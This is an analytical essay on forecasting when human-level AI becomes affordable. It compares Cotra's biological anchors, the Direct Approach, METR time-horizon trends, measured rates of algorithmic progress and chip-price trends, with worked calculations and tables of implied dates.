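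"Algorithmic progress" can be stretched to cover almost anything. Alexander points out that a person with unlimited computation could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, or get intelligence by rerunning evolution. By this reasoning, every later discovery only reduces the computation needed to do something already possible. He mocks his own point by imagining a Victorian scientist who expects spaceships to come from building ever larger ships. The scientist says that people could always reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it, and that he only wants more efficient ships.

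The same problem appears in the arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster puts the requirement at 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods, and the first human-level system appears in 2032 after a run of 10^28 physical FLOP. The forecaster can say that methods improved a millionfold, or a billionfold if the run took only 10^25 FLOP. An observer sees only the size of the final run, which equals the requirement divided by the gain from better methods, so many pairs of numbers fit the same result. The model becomes testable only if the forecaster commits to both numbers in advance. If methods improve threefold a year, for instance, they are about 530,000 times as good by 2032, and the run should take about 2×10^28 FLOP. A successful run of 10^25 FLOP would then count against the forecast.

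Some discoveries don't fit the formula. If no amount of computation is enough with 2020 methods, the requirement is infinite, and dividing it by any finite gain leaves it infinite. Cotra recognized that a breakthrough might make an impossible task feasible, but she estimated the rate of progress from studies of steady improvement on tasks researchers could already do.

### If current methods are never enough

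Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, doesn't believe that large language models will lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, scaling up today's training runs won't produce it in any year, whatever the budget. Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that none of her anchors would be enough. If that figure is raised to 100 percent, her model gives no date, however much money and computation become available.

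This view is compatible with an early date. LeCun and Yudkowsky both doubted that scaling up language models would be enough, but a person who shares that doubt can expect a better method next year or in the next century.

Researchers could test part of the dispute now by training one series of models with 2020 methods and another with current methods, using the same range of computing budgets. If the 2020 methods need about the same multiple of computation to match current ones at every budget and on every kind of task, a single rate of algorithmic progress describes the difference well. If the older models level off on hard tasks while the newer ones keep improving, no multiple can describe the difference, and Yudkowsky is right about what the formula leaves out.

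Larger training runs will test LeCun's view. If effective compute grows by several more factors of ten and AI still makes no progress on professional work that it can't yet do, the case that current methods are not enough becomes much stronger. If a language model trained by recognizable descendants of those methods does nearly all such work, he is wrong. Yudkowsky's expectation would be borne out if a different kind of system did that work first, using far less computation than forecasters had predicted.

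## How much computation human-level AI needs

The four views first disagree about how much computation human-level AI needs, which is also the quantity with the least direct evidence. Cotra's range covers about 22 orders of magnitude, Crox inferred about 2×10^32 FLOP, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can usefully estimate the requirement in advance.

### From convincing text to a training run

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) object in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* that the biological anchors predict nothing about systems below human level, so nobody can test them against past results. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, starts from how well language models predict text. It assumes that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a person's, the model is at least as competent as the person. For example, if a model writes long software projects that work as well as the ones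 people publish, it has learned to program, at least in effect.

The calculation begins with a model's loss, which is its average surprise at each next token. Even a perfect model would be surprised sometimes, because people's writing is not fully predictable, so what matters is the excess over that minimum. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had fitted a formula to many training runs in 2022:

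loss = minimum + A ÷ parameters^0.34 + B ÷ training tokens^0.28

A and B are constants. If a developer divides its computation optimally between a larger model and more text, ten times the computation cuts the excess loss by about 30 percent.

The excess loss also measures how easy it is to tell the model's text from a person's. It equals the average evidence per token available to an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text. On average, a judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90 percent confidence needs about 1.76 units of evidence, measured in natural logarithms, and therefore 1.76 divided by the excess loss in tokens.

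Human judges need more text than that, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the amount by a slowdown factor. They polled staff at Epoch AI for its value, and the median guess was 53. The last input is how much text an expert should have to read before spotting the model. For chess they suggest 250 moves, because most games end sooner. For transformative AI they had scientific papers in mind, and the guesses centered on about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of an average paper.

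With these middle values, an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens, so the excess loss must be about 0.0044. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 2022 model trained with about 6×10^23 FLOP, had an excess loss of about 0.21 by the same formula. Making the excess loss 48 times smaller takes roughly 80 billion times the computation, or 5×10^34 FLOP with 2022 methods.

The estimate is extremely sensitive to the two guesses. It rises about three-million-fold if the expert needs ten times as much text, or if the slowdown is ten times smaller. The middle 70 percent of guesses about the slowdown run from about 10 to 290, and moving across that range alone lowers the estimate from 3×10^39 to 10^30 FLOP.

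### Why the result is a bound

Barnett and Besiroglu present their figure as an upper bound because passing the test is enough to show that a model can do the work, but may not be necessary. A program can beat people at Go, for example, without playing like them. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls the result a conditional forecast of an upper bound, because it holds only if the scaling law continues and the other assumptions don't introduce too much error. Hoffmann's team fitted the law to ordinary internet text and to runs no larger than Chinchilla's, and the worked figure extends it over another 11 orders of magnitude.

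The slowdown factor weakens the bound further, because it makes the bound depend on the judge noticing the mistakes that matter. A human judge misses most of the evidence an ideal judge would use. This is harmless if the missed evidence is about punctuation and word choice, but if the judge also misses a flawed proof, a model could pass without being competent. With an ideal judge, the same calculation gives about 10^46 FLOP, far more than Cotra's evolution anchor.

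Epoch AI's interactive model lowers the estimate from 5×10^34 FLOP to about 8×10^31 because the estimate is an upper bound. It multiplies the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP by 5/7. With Epoch's own assumptions about growth, the model gives a median of 2029 for transformative AI and a 10 percent chance that it comes after 2084 or not at all. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaces some of those assumptions with predictions from a forecasting tournament and still gets transformative AI by 2070, although the tournament's participants put the chance of that below 20 percent.

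Barnett's own distribution, from May 2023, is centered on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods and has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, which puts the probability of the range from 10^29 to 10^35 at about two-thirds. He too started from the Direct Approach and lowered its result by a few orders of magnitude. His earlier *A proposed method for forecasting AI* gave a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 methods and a hard upper limit of about 10^40.

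If methods improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2023, Barnett's figure of 10^32 is equivalent to about 3×10^33 with 2020 methods. This is the same as Cotra's genome median and a tenth of her medium-horizon median. The agreement only mildly supports either estimate, because Barnett used judgment to decide how far to adjust his figure downward and already knew Cotra's estimates.

### The largest training runs so far

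OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2×10^25 FLOP. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) to exceed 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5×10^26. These figures are estimates, because companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training. Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing 4.6-fold a year. If that pace continued, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 3×10^27 FLOP.

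The anchors assume 2020 methods, so comparing Grok 4 with them means estimating how much computation its training run would have needed with those methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year for five years, they improved 243-fold, and Grok 4's run was equivalent to about 1.2×10^29 FLOP. In that case, developers have already passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP. If the computation required halved only every 2.5 years, as Cotra expected, methods became four times as efficient over the same period, and the run was equivalent to 2×10^27 FLOP, a fifth of that median.

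The years in the table are calculated from assumed growth rates and are not forecasts. They start from 1.2×10^29 FLOP in mid-2025. The third column assumes effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year throughout. The fourth assumes the same rate until the start of 2030, when growth in spending slows to 20 percent a year, as in Epoch AI's median projection. After that, chip prices halve every 2.5 years and methods still improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows 4.75-fold a year.

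| Estimate | FLOP with 2020 methods | Year at 10.7-fold growth | Year if spending slows in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | Passed | Passed |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Center of Barnett's distribution | 3×10^33 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Direct Approach, middle inputs | 4×10^35 | 2031 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2034 | 2036 |
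| Evolution | 10^41 | 2037 | 2040 |

These dates are about two years earlier than those in the first worked example at the same growth rate, because Grok 4's run amounted to about 75 times the effective compute assumed there for 2025. With the medians in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* instead of Cotra's, the short-horizon year becomes 2028 and the long-horizon year becomes 2033.

Spending cannot sustain the third column's pace indefinitely. To reach the long-horizon median in 2034, a developer would need about 60,000 times as much physical computation as Grok 4 took. If chips halved in price every 2.5 years, each dollar would buy 11 times as much computation by then, and the developer would still have to spend about 5,500 times as much money. Even starting from a run that cost $200 million in 2025, that would come to $1.1 trillion.

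The evolution row is also not a firm upper bound. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that rerunning evolution would mean simulating an environment for the animals as well, which could take far more computation than storing text or running a simple video game.

### What passing an anchor shows

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent, so a forecaster who shares her views would learn very little from its failure. Dropping it and scaling up the rest raises the short-horizon weight from 20 percent to 21. If developers also get through the short-horizon range without producing human-level AI, the medium horizon's weight rises to 40 percent, and the chance that no anchor is enough goes from 10 percent to 13. If the genome and medium-horizon anchors fail as well, that chance reaches 29 percent. At that point the evidence would favor the view that the method is missing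 something.

Training runs larger than an anchor's median don't rule the anchor out, since half of its probability lies above the median. Epoch AI's Direct Approach raised a related problem because it had put some probability on requirements below 10^25 FLOP, a size that training runs had already reached. Deleting only that part would leave 1.1×10^25 as likely as before, but a run that falls short at 10^25 is also evidence against needing only slightly more. Epoch AI instead treats the arrival of transformative AI as a chance event that becomes more likely each year as runs get larger, so each year without it also lowers the probability of requirements slightly above the largest run so far.

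By this reasoning, the lack of human-level AI since Grok 3 is evidence against requirements a little above 10^26 FLOP with current methods. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If none reaches human level, that would be stronger evidence than a single failed run, but weaker than 30 independent failures, because developers use similar methods and may all lack the same training data.

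A forecaster also has to decide whether the test has failed. A model trained in 2025 might be able to do more than its developer has so far got it to do, and people who disagree about what counts as human-level can use the same model to reach different conclusions about the anchor.

### Two kinds of horizon

METR's measurements of long tasks look like a way to test Cotra's most uncertain input, the effective horizon length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, ranging from picking a shell script out of four files (three seconds) to making a trading simulator run 30 times as fast (eight hours). METR timed skilled professionals on most of them, then fitted a curve for each model of success rate against human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes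 50 percent. The time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, in hours of human work. Cotra's effective horizon is the amount of experience it takes, during training, to tell whether a small change to the model improves it. A model might learn from quick feedback and still complete long tasks, just as a student can learn algebra from exercises marked every few minutes and then use it in a month-long project. Until 2024, language models learned mainly by predicting the next token, which gives immediate feedback, and their time horizons kept doubling.

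In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concludes from METR's results that the short-horizon (seconds) anchor "is ruled out", since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and human-level AI clearly needs more. This confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with how long it waits for feedback in training. The anchor supposes that short feedback is enough to train a model for everything it needs to do, including long tasks, and METR's results make that somewhat more plausible. Reasoning models complicate the evidence, because a reward that comes only with the final answer means a longer effective horizon.

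The choice of horizon matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether human-level AI is one year away or eight. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, and in the table they are reached in 2027 and 2034. Alexander also argues that the choice hardly matters, because the forecast crosses twelve orders of magnitude anyway, but seven is more than half of twelve. He is right that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the median, because that anchor sits near the middle of Cotra's distribution, with some anchors requiring less computation and others more.

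METR's trend allows a separate, very rough estimate of the requirement. If time horizons double every seven months while effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, effective compute roughly quadruples with each doubling. Suppose a model of early 2026 has a 16-hour time horizon, METR's lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview, and about 6×10^29 FLOP of effective compute, which is Grok 4's figure extended at the same growth rate. A time horizon of one working month (167 hours) then corresponds to about 7×10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods, and one working year (2,000 hours) to about 10^34. If the horizon doubles every four months instead, as it seems to have done recently, the figures fall to about 10^31 and 2×10^32.

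These figures lie between or close to Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon medians. They apply to AI that does software tasks correctly half the time, which is well short of what a professional's employer would consider human-level AI.

### How the bar changes the requirement

Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their milestone partly because new employees often become useful after about a month. They found that horizons can differ by a large factor between fields, and they don't claim that an AI with a one-month horizon on software would be as good at other work.

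Requiring higher reliability also raises the amount of compute needed. The length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time is four to six times shorter than the length it completes half the time. If each doubling of task length takes four times the effective compute, making up a fivefold difference takes about 25 times as much.

The estimate also depends on who is used for comparison. On a few real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. Matching experienced insiders would therefore take 25 to 300 times as much effective compute as matching skilled newcomers. At 10.7-fold annual growth, that is a difference of one to two and a half years. Most definitions of human-level AI don't specify which group to use.

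AI is also much better at some work than at other work, so the computation needed to match humans at every skill depends on the hardest one. Suppose ten kinds of professional work need 10^30, 10^31 and so on up to 10^39 FLOP. AI can do half of them with 10^34 FLOP and nine with 10^38, but it needs 10^39 to do them all. Similarly, in Davidson's central case, doing all tasks takes four orders of magnitude more computation than doing a fifth of them.

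Some forecasters consider only the work needed for the effect they care about. Karnofsky, for example, asks about AI that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology. Such an AI could still be poor at teaching or selling. If those are among the hardest kinds of work to automate, it would need less computation than an AI that can do all human work, but if research is the hardest, it would need the same amount.

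### Measurements that would narrow the range

Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would read a text one word at a time, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, and signal when they were 90 percent sure which it was. They would earn more for being quick and for being right as often as they claimed. The researchers could then compare the volunteers' speed with the calculated speed of an ideal judge. If the experiment reduced the uncertainty about the slowdown from a factor of 30 to a factor of 3, it would narrow the Direct Approach's range by about six and a half orders of magnitude.

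They also suggest applying the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where researchers already know how much computation it took to match the best players. If the calculated bounds were below the amounts actually needed, the method would be unsafe to use for harder work. If the bounds were all too high by a similar factor, forecasters could replace the 5/7 with a measured correction.

A developer could test Cotra's effective horizon by training copies of one model on tasks of similar difficulty that give feedback after a minute, ten minutes or two hours of work. If the computation needed for the same improvement rises in proportion to the delay, her formula is right and long horizons require as much computation as she thought. If it rises much more slowly, her long-horizon anchor is too high, and most of the 15 percent probability she gives it should move to the anchors that require less computation.

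METR's trend reflects both larger training runs and better methods, and it doesn't show how much each contributes. A developer could separate them by training models with the same methods but different amounts of computation, then measuring each model's time horizon on software tasks and other kinds of work. That would show how much more computation it takes to double the time horizon in each field. A forecaster who also specified the task length, success rate and human comparison that count as human-level could then calculate the computation required without relying on estimates of the brain's computation. The calculation would still assume that the trend continues beyond the longest tasks tested.

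## How fast better methods cut the cost

A training run that would take 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods would take about 1.7×10^29 with 2030 methods if researchers cut the compute needed to a third each year. If they only halved it every 2.5 years, the run would take about 6×10^32 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times as much. Cotra assumed a rate close to the slower one, and most rates measured since then are faster.

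Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and comparing how much computation developers needed to reach it in different years. If reaching a given test score took 10^22 FLOP in 2020 and 10^21 in 2022, methods improved tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

### The study behind Cotra's rate

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which compared newer networks with AlexNet, a 2012 network whose success at recognizing images set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 percent of ImageNet test pictures. Hernandez and Brown retrained newer networks, mostly from public code, until each matched that score, and counted the operations the training took. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation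 than AlexNet. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

The result depends partly on when AlexNet's designers stopped training it. The network was within 0.3 percentage points of its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If they had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, partly because nobody could yet work directly on a transformative task. She also thought a transformative model might combine several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and movement, and that halving the compute needed to train it might require progress on each. Christiano had told her that an older study by Grace, covering six fields, was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

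Hernandez and Brown also found evidence of a faster rate. In machine translation, a new design needed 61 times less computation than a system from three years earlier, an improvement of almost fourfold a year. They found even faster gains in Go and Dota, but over a year or less and within single research groups. Translation was closer than image recognition to the language models that developers went on to scale up, and a forecaster who had used the translation rate would have come close to the later measurements.

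### Alexander's review of the errors

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compares Cotra's inputs with figures that Crox took from Epoch AI. He finds that she was nearly right about spending and chip prices. She left out the trend toward longer training runs, which also increase the amount of physical computation. Her large error was about how fast methods would improve, which was 200 percent a year instead of the 30 percent she expected.

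Alexander blames the choice of AlexNet. Matching it was easy by 2019, and he thinks researchers had already found the large savings in computation, while work at the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* raises the related problem that measured savings depend on the performance threshold. An old method can reach a low threshold with a little more computation, so new methods appear to save little, but it might need almost unlimited computation to reach a high one, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to new methods.

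Hernandez and Brown had checked a harder threshold and found almost the same rate, a halving every 17 months. But a later study of image recognition fitted a formula to many results instead of choosing one threshold, and found a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI uses that rate in its interactive forecast, adjusting separately for the difference between recognizing images and transformative work. Cotra's error therefore seems to come partly from the choice of threshold and partly from the choice of field.

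Her decision to lengthen the halving time explains much of the rest. In the worked example with a requirement of 10^34 FLOP, using the 16-month halving time unchanged moves the date from 2042 to 2039, and a threefold annual gain moves it to 2034. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about three of the eight years between 2034 and 2042.

Alexander also says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but this appears to be a mistake, because her inputs imply 2.5-fold. She assumes that after 2025 spending grows 1.41-fold a year and FLOP per dollar grows 1.32-fold, so physical computation grows about 1.9-fold.

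The slip changes how much of the error came from methods. Epoch AI's figure for physical computation alone is 3.6-fold a year, nearly twice Cotra's rate. Correcting only that rate moves the example to 2035, almost as early as correcting only methods.

Alexander's diagnosis is right for the years before 2025, when the rate at which methods improve was the only input Cotra clearly set too low. She expected spending on the largest run to rise a thousandfold between 2020 and 2025, or fourfold a year. With cheaper chips, physical computation would then grow about 5.2-fold a year, which is more than Epoch AI's figure. A forecaster who uses her model for later years also has to reconsider the growth of physical computation.

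### Measurements on language models

The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that developers had tested on predicting the same collections of text. They then fitted the formula that relates a model's loss to its parameters and training tokens, modified so that each year of progress multiplies the effective number of both. A 2020 model might then do as well as a 2018 model with several times as many parameters and training tokens.

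The computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This interval corresponds to an efficiency gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out improvements made after that stage, such as training the model to reason.

Anson Ho, who led the study, has since given a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, calculated with updated data, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He also accepts researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the formula treats every developer as having equally good methods in a given year. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the formula can't reliably separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger models. Ho thinks the true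 growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the study found.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider range of tests. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. Their formula is

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k measures how much more computation helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. With the average k of 0.168, the yearly rise in b of 0.297 is equivalent to e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold less computation.

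This estimate depends heavily on the Llama models. The first two families give gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third gives twentyfold, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. When extra computation seems to help less, the formula attributes more of the improvement to methods. Ho and colleagues had no explanation for the third family's low k.

The largest estimate, which also uses the simplest method, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, found the least computation anyone had used to reach each score by a given date, and measured how fast that minimum fell. Between 2023 and 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. MIRI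 estimated a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

Results for single scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest came from a score that xAI first reached with Grok 3, which used an exceptional amount of computation. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched that score with far less, though nobody had discovered a much better method in between. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suggested that the result was largely due to such inefficient models. Removing Grok 3 and a large Llama model lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold.

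Ho's best guess is now that methods across all stages of training become ten times as efficient each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. He finds the implications hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would make the later model's methods nearly a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough for that.

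### Gains that depend on scale

One explanation is that some improvements save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At the smallest scale, the innovations together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so combining individual gains this way overstates progress.

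The largest innovation was the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to runs of about 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from dividing computation better between model size and training text, using a method that Hoffmann's team at DeepMind worked out in 2022.

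This evidence is indirect, because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and the projection goes five orders of magnitude further. Ho and colleagues (2024) had also tried formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time. Those formulas predicted the data about as well as the simpler one, so the historical record doesn't show whether that benefit has changed.

The measured rate also depends on which old method researchers compare against. Forecasts that start from Cotra's estimates need the rate of progress since 2020, when developers were already using transformers. Dividing Gundlach and colleagues' total gain of 3,360-fold by the transformer's 352-fold leaves 9.5-fold. Even if all of that came between 2020 and 2023, it would average only about twofold a year. The total leaves out better data and later stages of training, so overall progress was probably faster.

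Dependence on scale creates a problem for the threshold formula, which multiplies physical computation by the gain from methods as if they were independent. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training computation. If A is 100 and T is 10, even better methods add nothing. Raising T tenfold raises capability a hundredfold, because the larger run can finally use the methods researchers already have.

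If progress in methods depends on growth in physical computation, a slowdown in spending would slow that progress too. The dates given earlier for slower spending after 2030 assumed that methods would still improve threefold a year. If that threefold gain comes entirely from physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year, it falls to about 1.5-fold when growth in computation falls to 1.6-fold. A developer then reaches Cotra's long-horizon median of 10^38 FLOP in late 2041 instead of 2036. The date for the medium-horizon median moves only from 2031 to 2032, because developers have nearly reached that amount before spending slows.

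Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) also found slow progress at small scale. The researchers paired publicly known training methods from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of those years and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Methods and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. The researchers expected a faster rate for frontier models, partly because many innovations are meant to keep very large runs stable and have little effect on small ones.

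The table gives the date that each rate implies in the worked example, with physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year.

| Source | What it measures | Gain a year | Date for 10^34 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Assumption for transformative tasks | 1.3-fold | 2035 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 2034 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 2034 |
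| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction from experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 2033 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 2032 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks on one scale | 6-fold | 2030 |
| MIRI | Matching earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2028–2029 |

The dates are fairly close together because physical computation is growing so fast. At the 1.9-fold growth Cotra assumed after 2025, the measured rates give dates from 2028 to 2040.

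### Catching up and getting there first

Most of these studies measure how fast an ability gets cheaper after someone has reached it, but the affordability date depends on how fast the requirement falls for an ability that nobody has reached yet. MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier and claims to measure only catch-up.

Catching up is easier in some ways than being first, because the leader has shown that the goal is possible and may have revealed how to reach it. Followers can also train on the leader's outputs. If the first human-level system cost $10 billion to train and catch-up progress cut that cost 16-fold a year, a follower could match the system for about $40 million two years later, even without cheaper chips. This would greatly affect how widely the technology spread, but it would not reduce the cost of the first system.

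Hernandez and Brown give a reason to expect faster progress before an ability first appears than afterward. They estimate that scaling up an early game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. A study that starts with AlphaGo leaves out that reduction. Similarly, they thought their own 44-fold figure might greatly understate progress because it leaves out the gain from inventing AlexNet.

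Nobody trains the enormous model that older methods would need, so researchers can only estimate this kind of saving by extrapolating from smaller models. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues does this with the Llama families, which makes its sixfold rate more relevant to a first arrival than MIRI's 16- to 60-fold, though not more precise. I expect a forecaster dating the first human-level system would do better to assume roughly three- to sixfold, while allowing for gains well outside that range.

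### Data, distillation and longer reasoning

A gain belongs in the forecast only if the first developer to reach human level could use it, and that developer could use better training data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress, though he thinks new methods have recently begun to contribute more. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment supports his claim about data at small scale. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

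Gains from better data may be harder to sustain, however. Most of the collections in that experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only so much. Large models may also gain less from filtering, because they can learn from mediocre text without losing much. A comparison of computing costs also leaves out the cost of the data itself. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

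Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, does little to reduce the cost of building the first human-level AI. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training computation. But someone had to train the teacher first, so the two models together took 103 percent. A developer could use distillation to copy a human-level AI with less computation, but couldn't build the first one this way because there would be no human-level teacher. Weaker models can still help by writing practice problems or checking answers, and a forecaster should count both that help and the computation it uses.

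Letting a model reason longer when it is used reduces the training it needs to reach a given score. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training computation. This gain matters for predicting when the first human-level system will be built, because its owner can accept slow operation, but longer reasoning also raises the running cost.

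The fast measured rate may also reflect a single jump. A tenfold gain spread over two years multiplies the annual rate measured in that period by 3.2. If methods otherwise improved threefold a year, researchers would measure a more than ninefold improvement a year. A forecaster who extended that rate for another decade would be assuming five more tenfold jumps.

### Measurements that would settle the rate

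The most useful experiment would repeat the small-scale comparisons with much larger runs. A run of 10^23 FLOP would be 10,000 times the size of the largest run in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment. At the chip prices Cotra assumed for 2025, it would cost about $250,000, which is well within a large developer's budget. Researchers could train models with the methods and data of 2020, 2023 and 2026 at several sizes up to 10^23 FLOP, then test them on professional work. If the newer methods' advantage keeps growing with size, forecasters need to link progress in methods to spending.

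Training each recent model with and without material from stronger models would distinguish gains due to distillation from gains available to a developer with no stronger model to learn from. Testing each model with a fixed amount of reasoning would separate out the gains that come from using more computation when the model is run. Developers could help without running any experiments by publishing how much computation they use in the later stages of training, which outsiders currently have to guess.

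MIRI's prediction offers an easier test of the catch-up rate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on the index in September 2025 after training with an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP. MIRI predicted that by September 29, 2026, someone would reach 65 with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic predicted 3×10^23, about a thirteenth, but expected part of that reduction to come from models tuned to do well on benchmarks. A result near either figure would confirm that the compute needed to match old scores falls very quickly, but it wouldn't show how much the compute needed for the first human-level system is falling.

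## What chips cost and how much a buyer will pay

Better methods reduce the number of FLOP a training run needs. Its cost depends on how many FLOP a dollar buys, and someone has to be willing to pay it. Cotra expected the price per FLOP to halve every 2.5 years and spending on the largest run to double about every two years after 2025. Both trends have recently been faster than that, but shortages of chips, electricity or credit could slow them before anyone can afford human-level AI.

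### How fast chips get cheaper

Cotra's rate is a compromise between the rates of two periods. For decades, the price of computing had halved every one to two years, but from 2008 to 2018 it halved only every three to four. She thought the slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing, but she didn't want to project a single decade's rate over the next 50 years. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the improvements she could foresee over about 20 years. More efficient transistors would cut the price by a factor of 3, designs specialized for neural networks by a factor of 6, and cheaper production by a factor of 8. Together they would cut it by a factor of 144, which is a halving every 2.8 years. Her slightly faster rate leaves room for new technologies such as optical computing.

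*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her as calling these "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates. She had not interviewed any hardware experts or read the chip industry's own forecasts.

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett thought Cotra was too optimistic. He expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits, and he gave an 80 percent chance that her dates for hardware milestones were too early. The difference grows with time. Over 50 years, halving every 2.5 years cuts the price of computing by a factor of about a million, while halving every 3.5 years cuts it by a factor of only about 20,000.

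A commenter who works in the chip industry gave Barnett another reason for doubt. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. The chip maker TSMC spent $17 billion on a factory that opened in 2020. If both trends continued, one factory would cost 1 percent of the world's output by about 2047 and all of it by about 2080. The commenter estimated that if rising factory spending explains the recent gains, holding that spending to a fixed share of the economy would lengthen the halving time from 3.5 years to about 20.

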